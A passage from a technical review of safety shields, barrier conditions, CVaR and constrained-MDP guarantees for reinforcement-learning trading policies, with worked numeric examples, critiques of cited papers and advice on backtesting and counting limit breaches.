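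The variables ζ allow a barrier condition to fail at a penalty of ρ per unit. The paper calls them slack, but they measure a shortfall, whereas slack in a mandate is room to spare. If ρ is too low, the optimiser can breach a limit even when compliant portfolios exist. In the equity example, the multiplier on the 60% cap was 0.225. With a penalty of 0.15, the optimiser would choose 65% equities, while a penalty above 0.225 would hold this proposal at 60%. A proposal of 100% equities has a multiplier of 0.6, so ρ must exceed 0.6 to enforce the cap for every long-only proposal.

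The tests used an artificial options market without arbitrage and a simulated order book. The full system had smaller losses in the worst 1% to 3% of outcomes than a baseline that used only the quadratic programme, and similar results otherwise. The band and the limit on changes in trade size were the tightest constraints near the options' expiry, and the gate intervened more often during volatility spikes. When the policy was trained for average return instead of CVaR, the limits still held but the tail losses were larger. The paper presents these results in charts and up-or-down arrows and gives no figures for the tail losses, so readers can't judge the size of the improvement.

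The paper also claims zero violations of hard constraints, but only when the programme has a solution with every ζ at zero. That is close to saying that the filter enforces the limits whenever it finds a trade that satisfies them. What a risk manager needs to know is how often it finds one, and the paper calls failures rare without giving a rate. When there is no such trade, the system adds a penalty to the reward and logs the event, and the paper says plainly that it then guarantees nothing. (A separate theorem covers bounded errors in the predicted state.)

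### A shielded policy in a simulated market

The fullest trading experiment with a shield is in *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits* (Borjigin and He, 2025). The policy has one day to sell 100,000 shares of a stock that trades on two simulated exchanges. The other participants include two market makers, 1,000 random traders, 100 value investors and 10 momentum traders. Every minute, the policy chooses how many shares to offer on each exchange and the lowest price it will accept.

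Two of the limits resemble the example fund's. The policy may account for at most 10% of each exchange's volume in a minute, and it may not offer shares at a price more than a small percentage (for example, 0.5%) below the best bid. The shield cuts an oversized order to the cap and raises a price that is too low. A third rule bans trades between the firm's own buy and sell orders. Training used PPO on 4,000 simulated days and penalized the policy whenever it proposed an order that would have broken a limit, even though the shield corrected the order.

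Borjigin and He then ran 100 new days and measured cost as the shortfall against the starting price, in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

| Strategy | Average cost | Standard deviation across days | Largest share of a minute's volume | Breaches per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with shield | 2.15 | 1.8 | 9.8% | 0 |
| Learned policy without shield | 2.05 | 2.5 | 15.3% | 1.7 |
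| Orders in proportion to expected volume | 2.45 | 1.6 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Equal orders every minute | 2.80 | 1.1 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Sell everything at once | 5.50 | 4.5 | about 100% | 0 |

The shield added 0.10 basis points, or $100 on a $10m order, and the difference was not statistically significant. The policy without the shield still had 1.7 breaches a day, even though it had also trained with penalties for breaches.

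Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Borjigin and He give a 95% margin of error of ±0.10 for the shielded policy, but a standard deviation of 1.8 over 100 days implies about ±0.35. The strategy in the last row took nearly all of a minute's volume under a 10% cap but is listed with no breaches, so they can't have applied the cap to every strategy when counting breaches. Both problems are reasons to treat small differences in cost with caution, but neither undermines the comparison between the two learned policies.

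In a thinner market, with half as many market makers and random traders, the shielded policy's cost rose to about 3.1 basis points and the unshielded policy's to 3.0. The unshielded policy often took 15% to 20% of the volume to finish on time, and its results varied much more. Borjigin and He did not test a market too thin to sell all the shares under the cap. A risk manager would most want to see that case, because the firm would have to either exceed the cap or leave some shares unsold.

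Raising the cap from 5% to 10% of volume cut the cost from about 3.5 to 2.15 basis points, or 0.27 basis points per percentage point of volume. Raising it from 10% to 20% saved only another 0.15 basis points, or 0.015 per percentage point. These shadow prices suggest that a 10% cap costs little in this market, while a 5% cap is expensive.

Another test switched the shield off partway through the day. When volume on one exchange jumped, the policy sold about 20% of that minute's volume and got slightly better prices. In a separate run with the shield on, it stayed at 10% during the same jump. The policy had evidently not learned from the penalties in training to keep to the limit without the shield.

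The zero in the breach column does not show that the shield enforces every limit. The policy only sells, so it could not have traded with itself, and the experiment never tested that rule. The volume cap depends on an estimate of the current minute's volume. If 20,000 shares traded in the last minute, a shield that uses recent volume allows a sale of 2,000. If total volume then drops to 8,000, that sale makes up 25% of it. Delayed data causes a similar problem for the price limit. Borjigin and He argue that a tenfold increase in network delay doesn't affect the shield because it runs alongside the policy, but the bid it checks against would still be half a second old.

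### When no permitted action exists

Limits that are reasonable separately can conflict, leaving the filter with no order that satisfies them all. The fund that held $50m of equities under a barrier with κ = 0.5 has $49m after its bad day and must get down to $25m. If its shares are thinly traded and the volume cap allows sales of $1.5m a day, that takes 16 days, but the barrier condition requires the whole sale today.

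The gate in *Tail-Safe Hedging* can cause the same problem on its own. If two signals point in exactly opposite directions, no trade can agree with both. A trade of zero also fails, because it scores zero and the gate requires at least δ, which the paper recommends setting slightly above zero. The variables ζ don't help, since they relax only the barrier conditions.

The shields survey says that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements or have a fallback ready. A trading policy has no fallback that is always safe, unlike a drone, which can land, or a car, which can brake. Sending no orders is sensible for a fund that wants to buy more equities, but dangerous for a bank that has sold options and needs to keep adjusting its hedge.

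The fallback should therefore apply the limits in the order the mandate ranks them. A single penalty weight ρ for every shortfall doesn't reflect that ranking, and it makes the outcome depend on whether someone measured leverage as a ratio or a percentage. In the example fund, the volume cap ranks above the drawdown limit, so the program sells $1.5m a day, buys nothing and alerts the risk function. Borjigin and He suggest an emergency override with human approval for orders that can't finish under the cap.

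The optimiser can also fail for technical reasons, such as running out of time. *Tail-Safe Hedging* then switches to its baseline, which uses the quadratic programme alone. This seems an odd backup, because it relies on the quadratic programme that has just failed. A fixed rule that needs no optimiser would be safer.

### When the policy leans on the shield

When a shield corrects a policy's proposals, the reward may not reflect how far outside the limits they were. The optimiser turns both 75/20/5 and 80/17.5/2.5 into 60/27.5/12.5. The two proposals earn the same reward, so training does not favour the one closer to the cap. The policy's proposals can drift to 80% or 90% in equities without any visible effect until somebody switches the shield off or raises the cap.

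Raising the cap is more likely to cause an accident. If the client agrees to 70%, a policy that had learned to output 65% and one that had learned to output 90% would trade differently, although their trading records under the old cap were identical. According to the survey, learning algorithms keep their convergence guarantees under a shield only if its corrections don't change over time. A firm that changes a limit should therefore treat the combination of policy and shield as a new system.

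The survey recommends crediting each reward to the action that the shield executed, so that the policy doesn't learn that a forbidden action produced a permitted result. This corrects the training records but doesn't discourage forbidden proposals. A penalty on the original proposal does discourage them, although the switch-off test shows that it may not be enough. Another option is the safety loss that Yıldız and colleagues used, which pushes the proposal back inside the limits. Whichever method the firm uses, it should measure the distance between proposed and executed actions, because a policy that rarely needs correction is less dangerous if the shield fails.

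### When a limit blocks a trade that would reduce risk

Checks on individual orders usually can't distinguish an order that adds risk from one that removes it. Borjigin and He's shield raises the price of an aggressive sale, and they accept that the order may then not fill immediately. This normally keeps the fund from selling too cheaply, but in a falling market buyers may never return to the permitted price, leaving the fund with shares it was trying to sell.

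Other limits can also hinder trades that reduce risk. A cap on changes in trade size slows a sudden reduction in exposure as much as a sudden increase. The gate in *Tail-Safe Hedging* requires trades to agree with signals that may include estimates of profit, so it can block a sale whose only purpose is to cut risk. The paper lists "gate over-blocking" among its known failures and recommends a lower δ, but the gate would still block a sale that the signals oppose.

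Clipping one half of a paired trade can increase risk. Suppose a policy outputs orders to buy $10m of shares and sell $10m of index futures as a hedge. If the volume cap cuts the futures sale to $4m but leaves the purchase unchanged, the fund gains $6m of unhedged market exposure. The shield has to scale both orders to $4m and shouldn't send the purchase before the hedge has filled.

A firm can set wider limits for orders that reduce risk, but then it needs a definition of "risk-reducing" that the policy can't exploit. The example fund counts a sale as risk-reducing if it shrinks an existing holding without turning it into a short position, doesn't increase the portfolio's CVaR and isn't one half of a paired trade. The program checks these conditions using the risk function's record of positions, and ignores any label the policy attaches to the order. The head of risk can widen the fund's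 own price collar for those sales from 0.5% to an agreed 2% for the rest of the day.

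## What the safety guarantees assume about the market

A filter can stop any order that would take the example fund above 60% in equities, whatever the market does next. It can't guarantee that the fund will stay within its 10% drawdown limit, because drawdown also depends on tomorrow's prices. The methods described so far all have some mathematical guarantee, but the conditions under which those guarantees hold differ a great deal.

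| Guarantee | What it promises | What has to be true | After a change of regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on weights or orders | No executed order breaches the limit | The software has correct positions and prices, and orders fill as sent | It still holds, but the same weights may carry far more risk, and price moves cause more passive breaches |
| Barrier condition | The fund never crosses its floor | No price move exceeds a known bound, and the filter always finds a permitted trade | It fails at the first move large enough to use up the remaining room |
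| CVaR constraint | The average of the worst losses stays within the limit | Losses in training have the same distribution as losses in the market | The policy meets its limit only on the old distribution |
| Average-cost budget (CMDP) | Costs stay near the budget, averaged over the policies tried in training | The live market behaves like the training market | The average describes the old market |

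*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that hard and average-cost constraints both assume they will stay valid after deployment. Evidence from outside finance suggests that this assumption often fails. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on a diabetes simulator. Policies that met their constraints in training frequently broke them on new patients. A filter that blocked unsafe actions restored much of the safety, and for the stronger algorithms it raised the time patients spent in the target glucose range by 13–14%. But the filter relied on a learned model of how patients respond. A filter for trading would also need a model to predict the market, and a change of regime can make that model wrong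 too.

### Proof of the barrier guarantee

*Tail-Safe Hedging* contains a theorem that covers markets that don't move exactly as the model predicts. The barrier function *h*, as before, measures the room left before a limit. The next state is

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t)+g(x_t)u_t+w_t ,$$

where *u*ₜ is the executed trade, *f* + *gu* is the predicted state and *w*ₜ is the part of the move that the model missed. The theorem assumes that *w*ₜ is never larger than a known number $\bar w$, and that *h* changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in the state. It also assumes that the filter enforces the barrier condition with a safety margin ε:

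$$h\big(f(x_t)+g(x_t)u_t\big)\ \ge\ (1-\kappa\,\Delta t)\,h(x_t)+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\ge L\bar w .$$

Here κ is a rate per unit of time and Δ*t* is the time between trades, so κΔ*t* is the share of the room that the fund may use in one step. The proof takes one line. The surprise can lower *h* by at most $L\bar w$, and the margin is at least that large, so

$$h(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ h\big(f(x_t)+g(x_t)u_t\big)-L\bar w\ \ge\ (1-\kappa\,\Delta t)\,h(x_t)+\varepsilon-L\bar w\ \ge\ (1-\kappa\,\Delta t)\,h(x_t)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

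If the fund starts within its limit, it is still within it after one step, and the same argument applies to every later step.

The last inequality is true only if κΔ*t* is at most 1, but the paper requires only that κ be positive. Suppose a desk sets κ at 0.5 per hour and trades every hour, so the fund may use up to half its room above the floor each time. If the desk then switches to trading every three hours to save on costs, κΔ*t* rises to 1.5. With $2m of room, the condition now allows *h* to fall to −$1m, so the filter would approve a trade predicted to take the fund $1m below its floor.

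The paper's optimiser also leaves out the margin ε, which the paper lists among the conditions of its guarantee. The optimiser only requires the predicted room to be at least (1 − κΔ*t*)*h* minus the shortfall ζ, so the theorem describes a stricter filter than the algorithm uses. Without the margin, a surprise of the largest permitted size can push the fund over its limit even when ζ is zero.

A fixed margin doesn't suit a portfolio, because the size of an unexpected loss depends on what the fund holds. If the example fund were fully invested in equities, a 5% fall would cost it $4.6m, so a fixed margin would have to be at least $4.6m to cover every portfolio. Even if the fund sold everything, its predicted room would stay at $2m, which is below that margin, so the filter would permit no trades. The margin should therefore scale with the fund's equity holding and fall to zero when the fund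 is in cash.

Another theorem in the paper gives conditions under which a permitted trade will still exist at the next step. It relies on the same bound $\bar w$, so a surprise larger than $\bar w$ can both breach the limit and leave the filter with no permitted trade.

### How large a fall the example fund can survive

The example fund's room *h* is still $2m. Let *d* be the largest one-day fall in equities that the filter allows for, κ the share of the room that the fund may use in a day, and *E* the amount in equities. If nothing else in the portfolio moves, the condition is *dE* ≤ κ*h*, or

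$$E\le\frac{\kappa}{d}\,h .$$

| Assumed fall | Share of room used per day | Most it may hold in equities | Value after a 5% fall | After a 10% fall | After a 20% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | all | $40m (43.5%) | $90m | $88m | $84m |
| 5% | half | $20m (21.7%) | $91m | $90m | $88m |
| 20% | all | $10m (10.9%) | $91.5m | $91m | $90m |

A 10% fall takes the fund in the first row to a 12% drawdown, although it met the barrier condition that morning. The fund in the second row only just stays within its drawdown limit. The holding depends only on the ratio κ/*d*, so using half the room with an assumed fall of 5% is the same rule as using all of it with an assumed fall of 10%. Fund managers have used this rule, called constant proportion portfolio insurance, since the 1980s.

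The S&P 500 fell by about 6% on 4 April 2025, 12% on 16 March 2020 and 20.5% on 19 October 1987. The fund in the first row would have fallen below its floor on all three days, and the fund in the second row would have done so in 2020 and 1987. The third fund would have missed its floor only in 1987, by about $50,000. US exchanges now close for the day if the index falls 20%, but this doesn't limit a fund's loss to that fall, because the fund can't sell while the market is closed and prices may be lower when it reopens. The bound has to cover the longest time the fund might have to wait before it can trade.

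The calculation also assumes that bonds and gold don't move. In the first row, the fund has $52m in other assets, so a 1% fall in those on the same day would add $0.52m to its loss. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold in a regime where bonds and equities fall together, even if equities fall by no more than 5%.

A cautious bound on how far the market can fall would require the fund to sell most of its equities or pay for protection. At its present weight of 55%, the fund has $50.6m in equities and can survive a fall of just under 4%. To survive a 20% fall, it would have to sell four-fifths of them, which would leave it little chance of recovering its losses. It could instead buy put options, which pay out when prices fall below a set level. These limit the loss on the shares they cover, but the fund must pay a premium and accept some risk that the seller defaults.

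### Estimating the bound from recent volatility

A firm could avoid such a large permanent cost by assuming small falls in calm markets and large ones in turbulent markets. Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026), in *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this in a trading system with a drawdown barrier. Their policy first learns to imitate a blend of five trading strategies and then trains on actual returns. On each day a filter predicts the portfolio's next value by assuming that every share returns

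$$r^{\text{lb}}=\mu-\sigma ,$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that share's returns over the last 20 days. The portfolio may use a tenth of its remaining room on such a day. If the proposed trade would use more, the filter replaces it with the nearest one that complies.

Allowing for a fall of one standard deviation gives a single share little protection. If returns are normal, the share does worse on about 16% of days, or 40 trading days a year. A diversified portfolio gets more protection, because the filter assumes that every share has a bad day at once. With 30 equal holdings, equal volatilities and a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, this amounts to a fall of about 1.8 standard deviations for the whole portfolio, which does worse on about 4% of days. If the correlation rises to 0.8, as it may in a crisis, the assumed fall is only 1.1 standard deviations, and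 the portfolio does worse on about 13% of days.

The estimate also lags the market. Suppose the example fund uses this filter after a calm month in which equities rose by an average of 0.1% a day, with a standard deviation of 0.4%. The assumed fall is then 0.3%. A tenth of the room is $0.2m, so the filter permits $67m of equities, or 72% of the fund. That is above the equity cap, so the filter has no effect. If the fund is at its 60% cap and equities fall 5% the next day, it loses $2.76m and ends with a drawdown of 10.8%.

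If volatility then stays at 2% a day, the estimate after five days is still only about 1.1%, because the window contains 15 calm days. The filter reaches its most cautious setting about a month after the market changed, by which time the fund may already have lost as much as its limit allows. The same lag keeps the filter cautious for weeks after markets calm down. A shorter window would react faster but would be noisier, and a window of any length would miss a sudden crash until after it happened. Assuming a minimum fall, such as 10%, regardless of recent volatility would have protected the fund in this example.

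Orra and colleagues tested the system on 30 shares in each of four markets from January 2024 to September 2025. Its largest drawdown was 11.4% in Britain, 15.2% in India, 18.0% in the United States and 28.4% in Taiwan, where the index fell 28.7%. They don't state the drawdown limit for these tests. In a separate US experiment they tried limits between 5% and 20%, and the Taiwanese result exceeds all of them. This makes it hard to accept their claim that the barrier keeps the policy within drawdown limits in deployment.

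The barrier was still useful in the US test, where removing it raised the largest drawdown from 18.0% to 25.9% and barely changed the total return (53.0% against 54.0%). A risk manager could reasonably approve the barrier as a way to reduce drawdowns, but not as the control that enforces a hard limit.

### CVaR guarantees and the loss distribution

A CVaR guarantee depends on having the right probabilities for large losses, though it doesn't require a limit on how large they can be. *Tail-Safe Hedging* proves that the error in its CVaR estimate is at most a term that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of samples, plus a term for sampling the wrong share of the tail. But the samples come from a network trained in a simulated market, so taking more of them gives no information about crashes that the simulator leaves out.

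A second theorem in the paper addresses that problem by bounding the CVaR under every distribution for which the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between it and the training distribution is at most ρ. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes, and it is zero only when they are identical. The reasoning is sound so far, and the choice of ρ determines how different a market the bound should cover.

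The paper links ρ to a penalty that training already applies to changes in the policy, by assuming that ρ is at most a constant times the KL divergence between the new policy and a reference policy. This assumption is reasonable for differences that the policy causes, but it can fail when the market regime changes. The policy may then be unchanged, so the penalty is zero even though the distribution of losses is completely different. A firm that wants protection against a new regime has to choose ρ separately.

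Choosing ρ is difficult. If daily returns are normal with a mean of zero and their volatility doubles, the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is ½(4 − 1) − ln 2, or 0.81. To cover that change, a firm needs a ρ of at least 0.81 for each day. But this also covers a market where volatility is unchanged and the average daily return is −1.27 standard deviations. For the example fund, with a daily volatility of 0.51%, that is an average loss of 0.65% a day, or about 80% in a year. A policy trained to be safe in such a market would hold almost nothing.

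### Training against a set of market models

Robust reinforcement learning replaces the single training market with a set of possible markets $\mathcal U$ and looks for the policy that does best in the worst of them:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{P\in\mathcal U}\ J_P(\theta),$$

where *J*_P(θ) is the expected total reward in market *P*. If the real market belongs to the set, the policy's expected reward will be at least this minimum. A developer can apply the same idea to a constraint by requiring the expected cost to stay within budget in every market in the set. Either way, the guarantee ends at the edge of the set, so its shape matters as much as its size.

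Ma and Huang (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, choose a shape specifically for market impact. Policies usually train on historical prices, which don't react to the policies' orders, but live orders move prices. In a snapshot of Amazon's order book from June 2012, buying 100 shares would have cost $223.95 each, while buying 1,000 would have cost an average of $224.21 each because the larger order would have used up the cheapest offers.

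The usual uncertainty set is a ball, which contains every change to the historical probabilities up to a given size. A ball treats all directions alike, so if it allows for a purchase that pushes the price up, it must also allow for one that pushes the price down. Ma and Huang use a set shaped like an ellipse. Let *u* be the list of changes to the probabilities, which add up to zero. The set contains every *u* with

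$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert u-u_n\rVert\le\beta ,$$

where the points *u*ₙ are the foci and β sets the size. With one focus at zero, this is the ordinary ball. With two, the developer can put one focus at "no impact" and the other at the expected impact, which stretches the set in the direction that prices actually move.

Suppose a buy order can fill at five prices, from two ticks below the last price to two ticks above, and that each was equally likely in the historical data. (A tick is the smallest price step.) The second focus moves the 20% probability of an unchanged price to the two higher prices, half to each, which raises the average price by 0.3 ticks. If distance is the sum of absolute changes and β is 0.5, the worst case in the ellipse is an average price 0.4 ticks higher. A ball around the historical probabilities that is just large enough to contain the second focus has a worst case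 of 0.8 ticks, because it lets all the probability of the lowest price move to the highest. A policy trained on the ball would turn down trades that are worth making. (For this example, the paper's closed-form solution gives 0.35 ticks, so it doesn't always find the worst case in the set.)

Training then proceeds much as usual, except that at each step the program finds the worst *u* for the current estimate of future reward and adds the resulting loss to the critic's update. The policy can learn from historical data alone, without a simulator of how other traders respond.

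Ma and Huang trained policies on a year of data to May 2022 and tested them from June to December 2022 with simulated market impact. On Meta shares, the policy trained on the ellipse had a Sharpe ratio of 2.48, compared with 1.74 for ordinary training and −0.28 for the ball. It also did best on Microsoft. On the S&P 500 fund SPY, a simple momentum rule had a slightly higher Sharpe ratio (1.69 against 1.60) and a smaller drawdown, although Ma and Huang report that their method had the highest Sharpe ratio throughout. Three assets over six months are too few to establish much about returns. The test on a portfolio of five funds is more relevant to the method's purpose. As trading volumes rose to around $200m, market impact changed the robust policy's results very little, while the results of ordinary training deteriorated quickly.

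The method doesn't protect against a change of market regime. Ma and Huang alter only the prices at which orders fill and take the rest of the next day's market from history, so their set of possible markets contains no crash that isn't in the historical data. A firm could build a wider set that includes, for example, a market with doubled volatility and positive correlation between equities and bonds. Someone would then have to decide which bad markets to include, just as someone has to choose the worst daily fall for a barrier.

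### What a CMDP guarantee averages over

An average-cost budget allows some breaches by design, and the theorems about it allow more than a risk manager might expect. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) defines the violation over *K* rounds of training as

$$\Big[\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(J_C(\theta_k)-d\big)\Big]_+ ,$$

where *J*_C and *d* are the expected cost and the budget, as before, and the plus sign replaces a negative result with zero. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses a sum in place of the average, with the same effect. Rounds under the budget cancel rounds over it. If training alternates between a policy with 22 breach days a year and one with 2, and the budget is 12, the violation is exactly zero. The guarantee would suit a firm that picked one of its saved policies at random,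 but most firms deploy the last one or the one with the best test results.

A stricter definition, called positive violation, counts only the excess in each round, which gives an average of 5 days in this example. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Gatti, 2026) uses it for bandits, which are decision problems where an action doesn't affect later states. A risk manager should ask which definition a claim of "zero violation" uses.

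### Theory for markets that keep changing

Most CMDP theorems assume that the market's probabilities never change. In *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, Ding and Lavaei (2022) instead let the probabilities, rewards and costs differ in every episode (one run of the task, such as a month of trading). Their algorithm regularly restarts its estimates from scratch, so that data from an earlier market don't distort them for long.

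The violation bound depends on two *variation budgets*. The first, *B*_Δ, adds up all the changes in the market's probabilities, rewards and costs from one episode to the next. The second, *B*_*, adds up the changes in the best policy. In the simplest setting, and under one of two alternative conditions, the total violation over *M* episodes grows no faster than

$$M^{2/3}\,(B_\Delta+B_*)^{1/3},$$

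multiplied by factors for the number of states, the number of actions and the length of an episode. Dividing by *M* gives an average violation per episode proportional to

$$\Big(\frac{B_\Delta+B_*}{M}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

The average tends to zero only if the market changes less and less over time. If regimes switch at a steady rate, such as once every three years, the budgets grow in proportion to *M*, and the bound does not shrink as the policy runs longer.

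A trader could not know these budgets, because they add up future changes in probabilities that nobody observes directly. Computing *B*_* also requires knowing the best policy for every future month. Ding and Lavaei assume that an oracle supplies the budgets or upper limits on them. A trader could estimate them from past regimes, but this assumes that the market will change as much in the future as it did in the past.

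They also require knowing either how much the market and the constraints will change within each period between restarts, or a margin γ by which some policy can satisfy the constraint in every episode. The margin is easier to supply for some limits than for others. A fund in cash always meets an equity cap by a margin, but no such policy exists for a fund already below its drawdown floor.

Ding and Lavaei also measure violation as a long-run total, so good episodes offset bad ones. They justify this with supply chains and energy systems, where a policy counts as safe if supply and demand balance over time. A fund's client wouldn't accept small drawdowns in later months as compensation for a breach of the drawdown limit.

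*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) gives an algorithm that runs without knowing the variation budget, but the budget still appears in the bound, so the firm can't calculate the guarantee without knowing it. The total violation over *K* episodes can grow as fast as *K*^(7/8). At that rate, halving the average violation would take 256 times as many episodes, even if the variation budget stayed fixed. A second method in the same paper improves the exponent to 3/4, which reduces the factor to 16.

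A small variation budget may not help much if a limit covers a whole year. *Non-stationary Bandits with Knapsacks* (2022) gives an example that translates easily to trading. A policy may take risk on half the days in a year, and each risky day in the first half earns 1. In the second half, risky days either all earn 1 + Δ or all earn 1 − Δ. If the policy used at least half its allowance early, later risky days can earn 1 + Δ, and if it saved more than half, they can earn 1 − Δ. In both cases, the policy earns less than it would have with perfect foresight, by at least Δ times a quarter of the days in the year, although the market changed only once. Drawdown room is a similar resource, because room lost in the spring isn't available in the autumn.

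Gatti notes that when constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can ensure that both its average shortfall in reward and its average violation tend to zero. His algorithms have a total positive violation of roughly √*T* + *C* over *T* rounds, where *C* measures how much the constraints change. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) has a similar term in its bound for CMDPs. If constraints keep changing at a steady rate, *C* grows in proportion to *T*, and the average violation need not fall.

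An algorithm can guarantee low constraint violation if it accepts a weaker guarantee on reward. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) proves that total violation grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, even if an adversary chooses the constraints. With the paper's constants, ten market states, five actions and 95% confidence, the bound needs more than 100 million episodes to improve on assuming a breach at every step. At one episode per trading day, that is over 400,000 years. Such results are useful for comparing algorithms, but they can't support a limit in a mandate.

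Experiments with policies that keep learning after deployment are also discouraging. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy can become unsafe after a shift before its long-run performance drops, and that slow adaptation can cause bursts of unsafe behaviour. A desk that monitors only its returns could therefore miss the problem. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) compared existing methods on three control tasks whose dynamics change. The methods generally could not both satisfy their constraints and retain what they had learned earlier. For a fund, this forgetting could mean that a policy updated through five years of rising markets loses its ability to handle a crisis.

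## Testing the policy before it trades

Because every guarantee depends on assumptions about the market, a firm has to test how a policy behaves in markets the policy has not seen. Zhu and Cai recommend first testing a frozen policy on historical data, then replaying past crises, recording decisions in real time without sending orders, placing paper orders with a broker, and finally trading a small amount of capital. The policy gets more authority only after passing every stage.

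### Splitting the data and freezing the limits

The oldest data go to training, the next period to validation (choosing between versions of the policy) and the most recent to the test. A random split would make the test much too easy, because the policy could train on the days just before and after each test day, including days from the same crash.

Data split by date can still contain information from the future. A price history may contain only companies that survived, and accounting data may include later corrections. Zhu and Cai describe a published machine-learning strategy whose excess return disappeared once other researchers aligned the data with the dates they became available. They also warn that a policy can learn shortcuts, such as trading at a price that was no longer available when it made its decision.

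A single train-test split gives only one test period. In walk-forward testing, the firm trains on data up to a date, tests on the next few months, moves the date forward and repeats. *Financially Guided Deep Portfolio Optimization* (2026), which trains networks without reinforcement learning, used eight such steps to cover 480 trading days. Since each step normally trains a new policy, the results describe the training method rather than any one policy. The policy the firm deploys is trained on the latest data, so it can only be tested on data that arrives later.

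The firm should finalize the limits, the reward, the shield's settings and the pass mark before anyone looks at the test period. If the policy reaches an 11% drawdown and the desk changes the reward and tests again on the same data, the test period has become part of training. The desk may have good reasons for the change, but it needs new data to show that the change worked.

### Random seeds and trading costs

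A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, including the network's initial parameters and the actions it tries. Training runs that differ only in their seeds can produce very different policies. In *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026), the Sharpe ratio of a PPO policy varied by more than 4 between seeds. Yerra and Allam also trained a policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), another reinforcement learning algorithm. Their headline Sharpe ratio for SAC was 1.13, compared with 1.03 for holding the same shares in equal amounts. However, the average for SAC over seven seeds was 1.06, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

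Five random seeds are often too few. Rawat cites work by Agarwal and colleagues on a set of Atari games, where comparisons based on five runs per game would show a benefit more than half the time from adding random noise. Agarwal and colleagues recommend dropping the best and worst quarter of the runs before averaging. That makes sense for comparing algorithms, but a risk manager needs to see the worst quarter, because the firm will deploy a single policy and it could be one of those.

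The costs deducted in a test should include commissions, the gap between buying and selling prices, market impact and any charge for borrowing shares. *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* (2025) says that most papers in the field neglect these costs. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026) audited 75 trading tests of language-model traders and found that half deducted no costs.

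The choice of cost model can change which policy looks best. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) compared five algorithms on a portfolio task. With a flat charge of 10 basis points, PPO had the highest return (31%) and TD3 the lowest (26%). With a market-impact model, TD3 had the highest return (32%) and PPO earned 28%. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) kept the agents and prices the same and changed only how orders were executed. Rankings often changed in a two-asset market but were more stable with more assets. A firm should therefore test several cost models and report the cost at which the policy loses its advantage over a simple alternative.

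### From historical stress to real orders

A stress replay runs the frozen policy and its shield through past crises, such as March 2020 or the joint fall in equities and bonds in 2022. It shows how quickly the system would have cut risk and which limits would have conflicted. The crisis must not be in the training data, or the policy may have learned what happened next. Older crises are harder to replay because some inputs didn't exist (the VIX series, for example, starts in 1990). Testers can also alter the history by doubling the falls, delaying prices or cutting off a data feed. A good result applies only to the crises and alterations tested.

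A replay also leaves out market impact. Suppose the example fund sells equities as it approaches its drawdown floor. Its sales push prices down, the drawdown deepens, and the barrier condition requires more sales. A simulated market with other traders, like the one Borjigin and He built, can reproduce this loop, but the size of the effect depends on the developers' assumptions about how those traders would behave. For this reason, Zhu and Cai recommend testing against several models of market response.

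In paper trading, the firm runs the policy on live data and records the policy's decisions before the outcome is known. This removes hindsight and exposes late data, software faults and decisions that take too long. Zhu and Cai say that any update to the model should start a new record, so that the firm can't combine one version's good months with another's. However, paper orders don't move prices, and the broker's simulator can only estimate whether they would have filled.

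Trading a small amount of real money, say $1m of the example fund's $92m, shows actual fills, rejected orders and differences between the desk's record of positions and the risk function's. It shows little about market impact at full size and even less about profitability. A policy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has about a 24% chance of losing money over six months, so a small profit or loss at this stage is weak evidence of whether the policy is profitable.

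### Counting proposed and executed breaches

If testers count only executed breaches, a working shield will make almost any policy look compliant. They should run each test with the shield on and count breaches in both the proposed and the executed actions. Here are two invented policies under the 60% equity cap:

| Over 250 days | Policy E | Policy F |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a proposed breach | 3 | 210 |
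| Average excess over the cap on those days | 1 point | 25 points |
| Days with an executed breach | 0 | 0 |

Policy F's historical return depends largely on the shield, which chose the final portfolio on 210 of the 250 days. Changing the shield's distance measure could alter that return even if the policy stayed the same. The firm could require zero executed breaches of hard limits and allow proposed breaches on, for example, at most 5% of days in each regime. Reporting each regime separately prevents a long calm period from hiding frequent breaches in a crisis. The firm should also count passive breaches separately.

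When an executed trade breaches a limit on portfolio weights, the cause is usually a software or data fault. Testers can look for these faults before the policy trades by sending the shield millions of artificial proposals, including negative weights, missing prices and totals above 100%. Testing a drawdown limit, by contrast, requires market histories and some statistics.

### What a year without a breach proves

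Suppose the policy has the same probability *q* of a breach every day and the days are independent. The chance of no breach in 250 days is (1 − *q*)²⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest rate that is still consistent with a clean year at 95% confidence:

$$q=1-0.05^{1/250}\approx 1.2\%\text{ a day.}$$

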